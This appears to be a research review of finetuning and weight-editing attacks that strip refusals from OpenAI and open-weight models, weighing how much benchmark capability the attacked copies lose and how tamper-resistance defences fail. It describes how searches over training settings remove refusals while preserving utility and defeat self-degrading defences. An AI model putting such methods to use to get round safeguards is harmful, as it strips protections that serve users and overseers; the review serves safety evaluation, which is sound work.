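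The evidence for the other two models is weaker. All four reasoning tasks have two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 52.5% before finetuning, so its score had almost no room to fall toward chance. Kimi-Audio lost much more safety than reasoning, but its loss of reasoning was not slight. Its score fell from 63.7% to 58.4%, which means that, after correcting for guessing, the share of questions it could answer fell from about 27% to 17%. On the task that asks whether a person in a chain of truth-tellers and liars is telling the truth, its score fell from 68.0% to 51.6%, close to chance.

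Whether harmless finetuning weakens refusals depends heavily on the data. In Guan and colleagues' study, finetuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random Alpaca examples lowered its MT-Bench score by 1.79 but left its average harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, almost unchanged (1.18 before, 1.13 after). Finetuning it instead on 100 Alpaca examples chosen for their unusually strong influence on the model raised harmfulness to 3.47, close to the 3.55 that harmful data produced, and left the MT-Bench score at 3.85. Both finetuned models lost much of their utility, but only the second lost its refusals. A drop in capability is therefore no sign that a model has become unsafe, and a dataset that looks harmless can still make a model unsafe.

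Harmless finetuning can make a model safer. In tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers to 27.0% of unsafe prompts before it was finetuned on GSM8K and 8.5% afterward. Llama-3.1-8B finetuned on the same data was safer than the original on one set of unsafe prompts and less safe on another.

Some apparent losses of safety are really losses of capability. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues finetuned Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice science questions, its harmfulness rate rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. Models trained on that dataset often replied to unsafe prompts with a single letter, and the automatic judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend checking whether replies are coherent whenever a study reports safety scores, and they do this with perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to another language model. A copy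 finetuned on benign data that answers everything with one letter would also be a bad baseline for utility, unless the attack had trained its model to answer that way too.

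## How much capability do attacked commercial models lose?

Commercial models seem to lose little capability from finetuning attacks. Most attacked models stayed within a few points of their original MMLU scores, and their GSM8K results ranged from almost no change to a loss of about 5 points. The evidence is thin because the tests cover only OpenAI models, the newest from April 2025, and neither of the two main studies measured the utility of a benignly finetuned model as a baseline.

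### What an outside tester can and cannot do

A tester can run ordinary benchmarks on a model finetuned through a commercial service, because they can read its replies. Without the weights, though, they can't measure how far training moved the model from the original or calculate an exact KL divergence.

In *Attack via Overfitting*, Xie, Song and Luo (2025) could adjust only the batch size, number of epochs and learning rate on OpenAI's finetuning service.

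The finetuning service can also disrupt an experiment. When Xie and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on only ten examples, the job took about six hours. They could not find out why, and they switched to shorter training examples for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Providers also screen training data, and Murphy and colleagues lack scores for some versions of Claude 3 Haiku because this moderation blocked the training.

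A provider can change a model, or the software that runs it, between the test of the original and the test of the attacked copy. Using dated versions of a model reduces this risk, but an outsider can't confirm that nothing else has changed. The best available precaution is to test both models on the same day.

### Which commercial models customers can still finetune

OpenAI is closing its finetuning service in stages. Since 2 July 2026, according to OpenAI, only customers who had used a finetuned model in the previous 60 days can start new finetuning jobs. The choice of models had already shrunk by May 2026, when a customer wrote in the company forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that only GPT-4.1 and its smaller variants remained open to supervised finetuning, the ordinary kind that trains on example answers. Existing finetuned models keep working until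 OpenAI retires the underlying model.

Microsoft continued to let anyone who had become a customer by the end of March 2026 finetune GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on its Foundry platform. It promised to offer GPT-4o training until at least the end of September, so this training may have ended by now. It also promised to host the finetuned copies until 31 March 2027.

Google's finetuning options are less clear. Google Cloud's documentation from late 2025 covers finetuning for Gemini 2.5 models. StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026), a news item from June, also lists Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite. But in *Allowlist request*, a post on Google's forum from the same month, a customer said they could select only the 2.5 models and asked for access to 3.1 Flash-Lite. Google may have opened the newer models to some customers before others.

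The software company Tessl wrote in 2026 that customers could still finetune Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock, but did not name a version. Murphy and colleagues' study included only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024.

### FAR.AI's test of four OpenAI models

Murphy and colleagues published the broadest of these studies in July 2025. They attacked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but reported MMLU scores only for OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. They finetuned some copies on harmful question-and-answer pairs and others on pairs that also included a jailbreak.

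The test used 570 questions, ten drawn at random from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The models ran at temperature 0, and the prompt told them to begin each reply with the letter of their answer. GPT-4.1 then extracted the letter from each reply, because the models formatted their answers differently under different jailbreaks. This guards against most of the formatting errors that can distort a score. The differences in format also suggest that the test prompts contained the same jailbreaks as the attacks. If so, the scores measure the capability an attacker would get.

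GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 scored about as well after finetuning with a jailbreak as before it. GPT-4.1 mini scored lower after every kind of finetuning in the comparison.

Each score comes with a 95% Wilson interval. The simpler margin of 1.96 standard errors on either side of a score works badly near 0% and 100%, where it can run off the end of the scale. If a model gets a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ questions right, and $z$ is 1.96, Wilson's interval is

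$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

A score of 80% on 570 questions gives an interval from 76.5% to 83.1%. The simpler method gives 76.7% to 83.3%, so the choice of method makes little difference here.

Intervals this wide don't rule out some loss of capability. If two models score near 80% and their errors are independent, the margin on their difference is ±4.6 points, so a true loss of 3 points could easily go unnoticed. Checking whether the two intervals overlap can miss even larger losses, because the intervals separate only when the scores are about 6.6 points apart. A question-by-question comparison might have halved the margin, but the published results give a separate interval for each score.

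The instruction to answer first also limits what the test can detect. A model that must choose a letter before writing any reasoning relies mostly on recall, which finetuning often preserves even when it degrades multi-step work.

The MMLU comparison did not include models finetuned only on harmless data, so the cause of GPT-4.1 mini's loss is unknown. Murphy and colleagues finetuned two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on harmless data alone, but measured only how harmful they became. The omission matters little for the three models that showed no visible loss.

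In Murphy and colleagues' MMLU tests, any accuracy that three attacked OpenAI models lost on short multiple-choice questions was too small for a test of this size to detect. This result is narrower than their conclusion that anyone who releases a finetunable model also releases an "evil twin" that is "equally capable as the original model".

### Losses in school mathematics

In October 2025, Xie and colleagues published a comparison of five OpenAI models before and after an attack that finetunes a model on a few harmless-looking examples. They tested the models on GSM8K, MMLU and WritingBench (a test of writing quality) with no solved examples in the prompt, and averaged three runs of each test.

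The table shows the GSM8K scores. The paper gives no margins of error, so those in the last column are calculated from the scores, assuming that Xie and colleagues used all 1,319 test problems and that the errors in the two scores are independent.

| Model | Original | Attacked | Change (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87.2% | 82.3% | −4.9 | ±2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 92.4% | 88.6% | −3.8 | ±2.2 |
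| GPT-4o | 90.2% | 89.4% | −0.8 | ±2.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.3% | 85.7% | −2.6 | ±2.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68.8% | 69.2% | +0.4 | ±3.5 |

Xie and colleagues write that the finetuning "does not significantly impact the utility of the models", but they report no significance test. If they used the full set of problems, this is wrong for the two mini models. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as either model's less than once in 1,000 comparisons, and both results survive Holm's correction for testing five models. GPT-4.1's loss is borderline significant and does not survive the correction. The changes in GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo are well within the range of chance.

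These margins are probably too wide, because averaging three runs removes some noise and both versions of a model were presumably tested on the same problems. Comparing the two versions problem by problem could therefore turn GPT-4.1's borderline loss into a clear one.

The conclusion depends on the number of problems, which the paper doesn't state. Both mini models' losses would remain significant with about 460 problems or more. With 200 problems, the sample size Xie and colleagues used for most of their additional safety benchmarks, the margins would be ±7.0 and ±5.7 points, and neither loss would be significant.

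However, the scores cannot have come from a 200-problem test. Each run would score a multiple of half a point, so the average of three runs would be a multiple of one-sixth of a point, and no such multiple rounds to 92.4. A subset of another size is still possible, but the full set is the standard choice.

The losses look larger as error rates. GPT-4.1 mini's error rate rose from 7.6% to 11.4%, so it made 50% more mistakes. GPT-4o mini's rose from 12.8% to 17.7%.

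The attacks did more damage to the small models in the table, but differences in training, rather than size, could explain this. Xie and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on different examples from the mini models, because jobs on OpenAI's service were slow, and also varied the training settings from model to model.

The three runs also appear to repeat the test rather than the training. If so, the margins don't include variation between training runs, and a second attacked copy of GPT-4o mini might lose 2 points or 8. The utility comparison has no benign baseline, so the cause of the losses is as uncertain as in FAR.AI's study. Part of the losses could come from a change in how the models format their answers.

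Xie and colleagues cite increased scores as evidence that utility survives. GPT-4.1 mini rose from 85.2% to 87.4% on MMLU, and GPT-4o mini rose from 8.6 to 8.9 on WritingBench. But GPT-4.1 mini also got worse at arithmetic, and its gain in recall doesn't cancel that loss.

The MMLU gain also contrasts with FAR.AI's test, in which the same model's score fell. The two attacks used very different training data, and the tests may have used different prompts, so the results are compatible. The gain suggests that finetuning GPT-4.1 mini does not necessarily lower its MMLU score.

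### A test with a benign control

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, compared original, harmfully finetuned and benignly finetuned models. They finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated topics, and trained the controls on secure code with the same settings. This finetuning is related to a finetuning attack but is not an example of one, because its purpose was not to remove refusals.

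Each model was asked 228 MMLU questions, four per subject, ten times each. Neither GPT model showed a statistically detectable loss after training on insecure code. All the finetuned copies gave a valid answer letter every time, so formatting errors can't have affected the result. The three versions of GPT-4o also gave 300 correct answers out of 300 when asked to look up a number in a table, so they could still follow a basic instruction.

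The MMLU test was too small to rule out a moderate loss. GPT-4o's score fell by about 2.3 points, with a 95% interval that includes zero. If that interval is roughly symmetric, it also includes a loss of about 4.6 points, nearly as much as GPT-4o mini lost on GSM8K in Xie and colleagues' study. Asking each question ten times at a temperature of 0.1 adds little information, because the model mostly repeats its answers.

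Costa and Vicente found much larger changes when they had the models repeatedly answer a questionnaire on moral values as 100 different characters and measured how consistent each character's answers were. Across four model families, two of them open-weight, this measure fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code. Most of the drop therefore also occurred with harmless finetuning, and none of it appeared in the MMLU scores.

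### The tinyMMLU result from 2024

In December 2024, Palisade Research's *BadGPT-4o* reported that a finetuning attack had removed GPT-4o's safeguards without degrading the model, as judged by tinyMMLU and open-ended answers. This is weaker evidence than it may sound, because tinyMMLU contains only 100 questions selected from MMLU.

With 100 independent questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of ±7.8 points, and the difference between two such scores has a margin of ±11. tinyMMLU uses questions chosen to represent the whole benchmark and includes a statistical method for estimating the full score, so it is more accurate than 100 random questions on ordinary models. However, the question selection and the method are based on existing models' answers, and an attacked model may make a different pattern of errors.

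A 100-question test is too small to reliably detect a 5-point loss in accuracy, even if the original and attacked models are compared question by question. Suppose an attack lowers true accuracy by 5 points and ten of the 100 answers change. Each changed answer has a 75% chance of having gone from right to wrong. The loss would be significant under McNemar's test only if at least nine of the ten had gone from right to wrong, which happens about 24% of the time.

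### Missing benchmarks and newer models

None of these studies reports results on GPQA or MGSM, and such results are hard to find for any attacked commercial model. There is therefore little evidence on whether an attack through a finetuning service damages expert scientific reasoning or ability in languages other than English. GPQA Diamond and three MGSM languages together have fewer than 1,000 questions, so these tests would be easy to run on any model that customers can still finetune.

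The models in these studies are also old. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini from ChatGPT in February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The results show that an attack can leave a commercial model nearly as capable as before, at least on common tests, but they aren't enough to predict how much capability a current model would lose.

The biggest difference is that many newer models reason at length before they answer, which none of the models in the MMLU and GSM8K comparisons above was built to do. Finetuning could disrupt this reasoning. According to Google Cloud's documentation, supervised finetuning of a Gemini model leaves out its thinking process, and Google advises customers to turn thinking off in the finetuned model or set it to the lowest level. An attacker who followed that advice could lose whatever the original model gained from thinking. On hard science or mathematics, that loss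 might be far larger than the few points GPT-4o lost, while scores on a test like MMLU might hardly change.

A tester could measure the capability loss by running the original model with thinking on and with thinking off. The attacked copy's gap from the original with thinking on is the total loss, and its gap from the original with thinking off is the part caused by the finetuning itself.

Outside testers can't run this experiment on OpenAI's newest models. According to Tessl, OpenAI has confirmed that it will add no new models to its finetuning service before the service closes. OpenAI could still run the test itself, as it did for gpt-oss, and publish the scores.

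## How much capability do attacked open-weight models lose?

An attacker who picks good training settings can remove an open-weight model's refusals while lowering its scores on standard benchmarks by a few points. With bad settings, the model can lose most of its ability. Researchers have found both outcomes, sometimes in the same model, because anyone who has the weights can train dozens of copies and compare them. The tests of commercial models compared far fewer attacked copies.

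### TamperBench: the most harm for a limited loss

Hossain and colleagues ran TamperBench on 21 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Some are base models, which have only been pretrained, and others are assistants that developers made from such models. Five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a built-in defence.

TamperBench includes nine kinds of tampering. Six finetune the model on harmful data, and two finetune it on harmless text. The ninth disturbs the model's internal activity while it runs but doesn't change its weights, so it doesn't produce a tampered model in the usual sense.

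Hossain and colleagues trained 40 copies for each combination of model and finetuning method, or about 6,700 in all. A search program used the results of earlier copies to choose settings, such as the learning rate and training length, that might raise the StrongREJECT score, regardless of utility. The researchers also tested each copy on 560 MMLU-Pro questions, discarded copies that had lost more than 10% of the original model's score, and kept the most harmful of the rest.

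For every model, at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74 within this bound. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90 in the worst case. Each of the six harmful finetuning methods averaged between 0.76 and 0.84 across all 21 models, so an attacker's success didn't depend on using one particular method.

These results put an upper limit on how much capability a model has to lose in a good attack, but they don't measure the typical loss. Qwen3-8B starts at 59% on MMLU-Pro, so an attacked copy could lose up to 5.9 points (10% of its original score) and still count as a success.

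### The same search without a bound

Hossain and colleagues also picked the most harmful of the 40 copies regardless of MMLU-Pro score. For Qwen3-8B under full finetuning on harmful data, the copy picked this way scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59% before finetuning. After correcting for guessing, the share of questions the model could answer fell from roughly 54% to 9%.

Removing refusals from Qwen3-8B doesn't require a 41-point loss of utility. With utility loss kept within the 10% bound, LoRA finetuning on harmful data brought the model to a StrongREJECT score of 0.81, and finetuning on harmful data that included a jailbreak brought it to 0.89. A researcher who trained only one copy, with unlucky settings, could have reported the 41-point loss and concluded that the attack ruins the model. An attacker who tried 40 runs would have found settings that remove refusals with a much smaller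 loss.

Large losses are common unless they are filtered out. Hossain and colleagues used 48 combinations to compare benchmarks, and 28 of them showed a drop of at least 10%. Those 28 must come from copies chosen without the bound, which would have excluded nearly all of them.

There is still some trade-off between harmfulness and utility. When the researchers relaxed the bound from 10% to 20%, harmfulness rose further, most noticeably for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. An attacker who wants to remove the last few refusals may have to give up some capability.

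Successful attacks don't usually leave a model incoherent. Hossain and colleagues read ten answers to harmful prompts from each of eight models, before and after LoRA finetuning on harmful data. The number of incoherent answers fell from 12 to 1. Most of the improvement came from the Mistral base model and Qwen3-4B, which had often produced nonsense on these prompts before the attack. The sample is tiny and the comparison doesn't measure accuracy, but it suggests that finetuning can make some models more fluent.

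### Harmless finetuning and larger models

Finetuning on harmless text also made models more harmful, with what Hossain and colleagues call minimal capability loss. A customer could therefore weaken a model's refusals by accident and notice little change in its capability. But the 10% bound applied to these copies too, so the results don't show how much capability models usually lose from harmless finetuning.

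In a smaller experiment, Hossain and colleagues ran 30 trials of harmful LoRA finetuning on each of two larger models. Qwen3-32B reached a StrongREJECT score of 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, both higher than the 8-billion-parameter models of the same families. These scores suggest that the attacked models still wrote specific and convincing answers, but they could have done that after losing a good deal of accuracy. Hossain and colleagues report no MMLU-Pro scores for these runs, so the experiment shows that larger models are vulnerable but not how much capability they lose.

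### Five open-weight models before and after one attack

Xie and colleagues ran their attack on five open-weight models and five OpenAI models. They used the same training settings for all five open-weight models and did not search for better ones, so their figures aren't the smallest capability loss an attacker could achieve. The table gives the scores before and after the attack. The margins assume full test sets and independent errors, as they do for the OpenAI models. WritingBench scores are a judge model's ratings.

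| Model | GSM8K | Change (points) | MMLU | Change (points) | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22.4% → 19.6% | −2.8 ± 3.1 | 51.3% → 52.4% | +1.1 ± 1.2 | 7.1 → 6.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 74.8% → 70.6% | −4.2 ± 3.4 | 71.6% → 69.8% | −1.8 ± 1.1 | 8.2 → 7.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-3-8B | 62.7% → 60.9% | −1.8 ± 3.7 | 56.4% → 52.3% | −4.1 ± 1.2 | 8.4 → 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.3% → 81.6% | +1.3 ± 3.0 | 79.5% → 80.1% | +0.6 ± 0.9 | 8.9 → 9.3 |
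| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% → 89.7% | −1.5 ± 2.2 | 77.4% → 76.9% | −0.5 ± 1.0 | 8.0 → 8.1 |

The open-weight models lost an average of 1.8 points on GSM8K, close to the OpenAI models' average loss of 2.3 points in the same study. Llama-3-8B's loss of 4.2 points is the only one on GSM8K that exceeds its margin, and it is not significant after Holm's correction for testing five models.

The clearest loss is the DeepSeek model's 4.1-point drop on MMLU. If Xie and colleagues used a 570-question sample instead of the full benchmark, the margin of error would be ±5.8 points, and even this drop could be due to chance. The same model made the largest gain on WritingBench.

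Relative drops give a different ranking. Llama-2-7B lost 12.5% of its GSM8K score, which would exceed a 10% bound, although the drop could be due to chance. A relative bound is stricter for models that start with a low score.

How much capability Qwen2.5-7B loses depends heavily on the attack. Its GSM8K score rose by 1.3 points here but fell by 56.2 points after the attack in the *Token Buncher* paper. The two experiments used different training data and settings. They evidently also ran the benchmark differently, because the original model scored 80.3% in one and 89.4% in the other, but differences in testing can't plausibly explain such a large gap between the two results.

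### Direct weight editing as a comparison

If models keep their scores when someone edits out their refusals, then losing refusals does not by itself make a model less capable, and a finetuned model's capability loss probably comes from the finetuning.

In November 2026, Young compared ten original models with 42 edited copies on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, 500 from GSM8K, and the full IFEval, HumanEval and MBPP test sets. For each original model, the table shows the edited copy that refused the fewest harmful prompts. Scores are percentages, with the original model's score first.

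| Model | Refusals | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | IFEval | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 → 4.7 | 59.5 → 57.8 | 85.8 → 86.8 | 71.2 → 70.2 | 84.8 → 87.2 | 63.2 → 64.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.5 → 18.0 | 70.6 → 69.2 | 91.8 → 91.6 | 82.3 → 82.3 | 79.9 → 79.9 | 62.6 → 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.8 → 3.9 | 71.1 → 70.5 | 85.4 → 85.0 | 78.9 → 80.8 | 89.6 → 89.6 | 77.6 → 76.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9 → 14.0 | 79.6 → 79.6 | 96.2 → 97.0 | 80.6 → 82.4 | 97.6 → 97.0 | 80.8 → 80.4 |
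| Gemma-2-27B | 88.3 → 26.6 | 42.8 → 44.3 | 86.4 → 84.2 | 60.6 → 61.4 | 76.2 → 76.8 | 69.6 → 70.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3 → 0.6 | 85.6 → 85.2 | 96.6 → 97.0 | 91.5 → 91.5 | 92.7 → 86.0 | 71.4 → 67.2 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 83.2 → 3.6 | 52.6 → 52.3 | 88.8 → 88.0 | 84.3 → 83.0 | 61.0 → 57.9 | 44.0 → 42.2 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1 → 10.8 | 64.7 → 63.5 | 89.2 → 88.6 | 86.9 → 87.2 | 87.2 → 92.1 | 71.4 → 70.0 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 | 55.7 → 3.7 | 56.2 → 55.6 | 88.2 → 88.0 | 61.4 → 63.2 | 76.2 → 76.8 | 62.6 → 62.4 |
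| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 73.6 → 4.0 | 64.8 → 64.9 | 93.6 → 94.0 | 77.1 → 76.0 | 87.2 → 89.6 | 70.6 → 69.6 |

Most of these changes are too small to distinguish from chance. Young considers differences of 1 or 2 points to be noise. Across all 42 copies, the average change was −0.6 points on MMLU-Pro, −0.2 on GSM8K, −0.2 on IFEval, −0.3 on HumanEval and −1.3 on MBPP. Each copy's average change across the five benchmarks ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9.

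The worst losses were in coding. One editing method produced the largest loss on every benchmark: 4.7 points on MMLU-Pro, 4.0 on GSM8K, 3.7 on IFEval, 6.7 on HumanEval and 13.2 on MBPP. The 13.2-point loss was in OLMo-2-32B, which lost 30% of its MBPP score but only 0.3 points on MMLU-Pro and 0.2 on GSM8K.

The edited copy that lost 53 points on HumanEval showed a more extreme version of the same pattern. Young made this copy of Gemma-4-31B as a control and did not count it among the 42. It also lost 33.6 points on MBPP, but its five-benchmark average implies that its GSM8K score changed by less than a point. In Young's 2025 comparison, by contrast, GSM8K scores fell the most.

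A small capability loss means less when the edit barely reduced refusals. One edited copy of Gemma-4-31B refused 90.1% of harmful prompts, slightly more than the original, so its nearly unchanged scores are little evidence of how much capability is lost when refusals are removed. Eight of the 42 copies refused fewer than 5% of the prompts, and their average score changes ranged from −2.6 to +0.5 points. Editing could therefore remove nearly all refusals with little capability loss, though not with every method on every model.

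Young also tested eight edited models published by others. Four of them refused less often than Young's best copy of the same original, and their average scores were within a point of the original's. One edited Qwen3.8-27B refused only 1.4% of harmful prompts. So Young's cautious search, which accepted only copies with a small first-token KL divergence, does not fully explain the small capability loss.

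These studies do not prove that editing reduces capability less than finetuning does, because they did not run both on the same models with the same tests. On Qwen2.5-7B, Young's edits changed the GSM8K score by between −1.8 and +1.0 points, and Xie and colleagues' finetuning raised it by 1.3 points. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* did find that edited models gave better open-ended answers than finetuned ones, but none of Young's five benchmarks measures the quality of such answers.

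### Defences that cost more than the attack

Even before anyone attacks a model, a defence against tampering can lower its utility for every user, including those who would never misuse it.

In the most extreme case, Llama-3-8B-Instruct defended with TAR scores about 18% on MMLU-Pro, against about 45% for the undefended model. Errors in answer format account for only a small part of the gap. This 27-point loss is six times the maximum loss of 4.5 points that TamperBench allows for an attack on the undefended model. TAR lowered the worst-case StrongREJECT score after an attack by 0.12, to about 0.76. CRL, another defence, kept the MMLU-Pro score at about 45% but left the worst-case StrongREJECT score at 0.87, almost the same as without a defence.

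Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using the original papers' default settings where possible. CTRL and T-Vaccine destroyed most of the two Llama models' measured ability, leaving them at between 7% and 9% on MMLU-Pro. They also failed to protect the models' refusals, as attacks still brought these models to an average StrongREJECT score of at least 0.70.

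Ordinary finetuning on the same data did similar damage to CTRL, so CTRL's central idea may not be the cause. T-Vaccine's developers had measured utility only after further finetuning on an ordinary task, and Hossain and colleagues suggest that the developers may not have designed it to work well before then. Such a design suits open-weight models poorly, because many people use them exactly as downloaded.

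A relative utility bound also fails for models this weak. Ten per cent of an 8% score is 0.8 points, or between four and five of the 560 questions, and a model that already scores below guessing has almost no measured ability left to lose. An attack might even restore some of its ability by teaching it to answer questions again. The comparison of defences reports only harmfulness, so it doesn't show whether that happened.

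Better settings can reduce the utility a model loses to a defence, just as they can for an attack. Hossain and colleagues searched for good settings for two defences, Booster and a variant of TAR, on the same three models. The search reduced the utility loss in five of the six cases. With Booster, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's loss on MMLU-Pro fell from 14 to 8 points, and with the TAR variant, Llama-3-8B's loss fell from 13 to 7.

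The tuned version of Booster cut Qwen3-8B's StrongREJECT score from 0.56 to 0.07 under a deliberately weakened attack. Under a full-strength attack, no version of either defence kept any model's score below 0.82. A developer would therefore give up 7 or 8 points of utility for protection that fails against a determined attacker.

Defences that remove dangerous knowledge instead of strengthening refusals have a similar problem. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight such methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to try to erase hazardous biology knowledge. Before any attack, all the methods except GradDiff and an adapted version of TAR had lowered the model's MMLU score by between 1 and 5 points and its MT-Bench score by at most 1 point on a ten-point scale.

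| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MMLU | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Hazardous biology, before tampering | Hazardous biology, after the strongest tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64% | 7.8 | 70% | 71% |
| Six other methods | 59–63% | 6.8–7.8 | 24–32% | 57–71% |
| GradDiff | 52% | 1.3 | 25% | 67% |
| TAR | 54% | 1.2 | 28% | 36% |

In the two failures, the MMLU drop of 10 to 12 points seems moderate, but both models score near the bottom of the MT-Bench scale. Che and colleagues note that these models often struggled with basic fluency. Most of the damage would not have shown up on a multiple-choice test alone.

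TAR was also the only method that kept the biology score low after tampering (guessing gives 25%). This is hard to count as a success, because the TAR model could barely hold a conversation, even though Che and colleagues had picked the version of each method that best balanced forgetting and utility. A model that answers badly in general may resist attacks partly because it has little ability left to recover.

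### A defence meant to ruin the tampered model

Some defences accept that an attacker can remove a model's refusals, and try to make the resulting model useless. One example in TamperBench is SDD (self-degraded defence). Its developers train the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant text. If someone later finetunes the model on harmful answers, that finetuning is supposed to reduce its general ability as well.

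SDD partly worked in a simple test. Hossain and colleagues repeated an experiment from the original SDD paper and found that the defended model withstood finetuning on ten examples. With 50 or 100 examples, its MMLU-Pro score fell, as SDD's developers intended. To get this effect, Hossain and colleagues had to apply the defence with a learning rate 40 times the original.

The SDD defence failed against a search over attack settings. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the average harmfulness of the attacked SDD models was within 0.04 of the undefended models'. That average included only copies that had lost no more than 10% of their MMLU-Pro score, so the search had found settings that removed the refusals without triggering the capability collapse.

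The contrast between bounded and unbounded searches matters in practice because a self-degrading defence has to make capability loss unavoidable, and a few attacks that happen to ruin the model can't show that. One failure doesn't rule out the approach, but evaluators should test new defences of this kind with a search that rewards the attacker for preserving utility.

### Model size and generation

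It would be useful to know whether larger or newer models lose less when someone attacks them. The available results show no consistent trend.

In TamperBench, loosening the bound on capability loss raised harmfulness most in two models, which had 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Small models may have less capacity to spare, so that removing their refusals does more damage. The result could also arise because the bound is relative, which allows a weak model to lose fewer points. The smallest models also reached lower harmfulness scores, mainly because their answers were less specific and convincing. Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 under malicious attacks and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84, although they refused about equally often. A low harmfulness score for a small model is therefore poor evidence that its safeguards worked.

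Young's edited models allow a rough comparison between generations. Averaged over four editing methods and five benchmarks, the loss rose from 0.1 points for Gemma-2-27B to 1.7 for Gemma-4-31B. Editing lowered OLMo-2-32B's average score by 2.2 points but raised Olmo-3.1-32B's by 0.4. The Mistral models' loss shrank from 0.9 to 0.1 points, and the larger Qwen models' loss grew by about 0.3.

Part of the OLMo difference may come from weaker edits, because three of the four methods left many more refusals in the newer model. The fourth method left similar refusal rates in both, 13.3% and 10.8%, yet the older model lost 4.2 points and the newer one gained 0.4. This suggests that some difference between the models themselves matters. Young's pairs differ in architecture, size, training and age, so the data aren't enough to identify the cause.

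Model size explains little within Young's sample either. The average change was −0.5 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and +0.2 for the 7-billion-parameter one, while average changes for the models with 22 to 32 billion parameters ranged from −2.2 to +0.4.

There is little evidence on utility above 32 billion parameters. The main exception is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, in which OpenAI attacked its own model. Young tested only dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and cautions that the results may not carry over to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights at a time. Young also ran every test with reasoning switched off. Qwen3.8-27B normally reasons before it answers, so an edit could have damaged that ability without affecting any of the scores in the table.

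## Does a model that keeps its benchmark scores keep its capacity for harm?

A tampered model that keeps its benchmark scores usually keeps much of its capacity for harm, but the scores alone can't prove this. MMLU and GPQA consist of harmless questions, so a steady score doesn't show that the model would answer a harmful request correctly. StrongREJECT doesn't show this either, because its judge doesn't check the facts. A tampered model could score well on all three and still give harmful instructions that fail.

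Murphy and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their study, writing that StrongREJECT "is not a true harmful task capabilities benchmark" because it doesn't assess whether answers are correct or comprehensive. They consider MMLU a useful proxy, but it doesn't directly measure harmful capability either. The limit matters more as attacks improve. Their strongest attacks brought every model close to the top of the StrongREJECT scale. Once all attacked models comply with harmful requests, the danger depends on how capable they are.

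A model's capacity for harm is hard to measure directly, because researchers can't try out harmful instructions in the real world and a public benchmark of sophisticated harmful tasks could serve as a manual. Researchers have instead tested models on harmless knowledge close to the dangerous subject, made models refuse harmless questions and then broken the refusal, and compared versions of a model that refuse nothing.

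### Harmless tests close to the dangerous subject

A proxy test covers knowledge or skills that a dangerous project would need but that are harmless in themselves. WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP, is the most common proxy test in research on safeguards. Subject experts wrote its four-option questions about dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and harmful applications.

Proxy tests are necessary because a model can do well on general benchmarks without having dangerous knowledge. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data filtered to remove text about dual-use biology. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests such as MMLU but much worse on WMDP-Bio.

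Benchmark scores and hazardous knowledge can also change separately when researchers try to erase knowledge from a trained model. One method that Che and colleagues tested cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's WMDP-Bio score by 44 points but its MMLU score by only 3, so an auditor who looked only at MMLU could not have told whether an attacker had restored the hazardous knowledge.

In TamperBench, changes in LAB-Bench scores were uncorrelated with changes in MMLU-Pro scores, so we can infer little about a tampered model's biology research skills from whether it meets a utility bound on MMLU-Pro.

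Knowing facts is only part of laboratory work, and several newer tests focus on troubleshooting failed experiments. OpenAI used most of the tests below before it released gpt-oss. The expert scores come from people with relevant training and depend heavily on how the researchers combined their answers.

| Test | Questions | Form of the answer | Expert score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108, on errors in published lab procedures | short text | median 42% |
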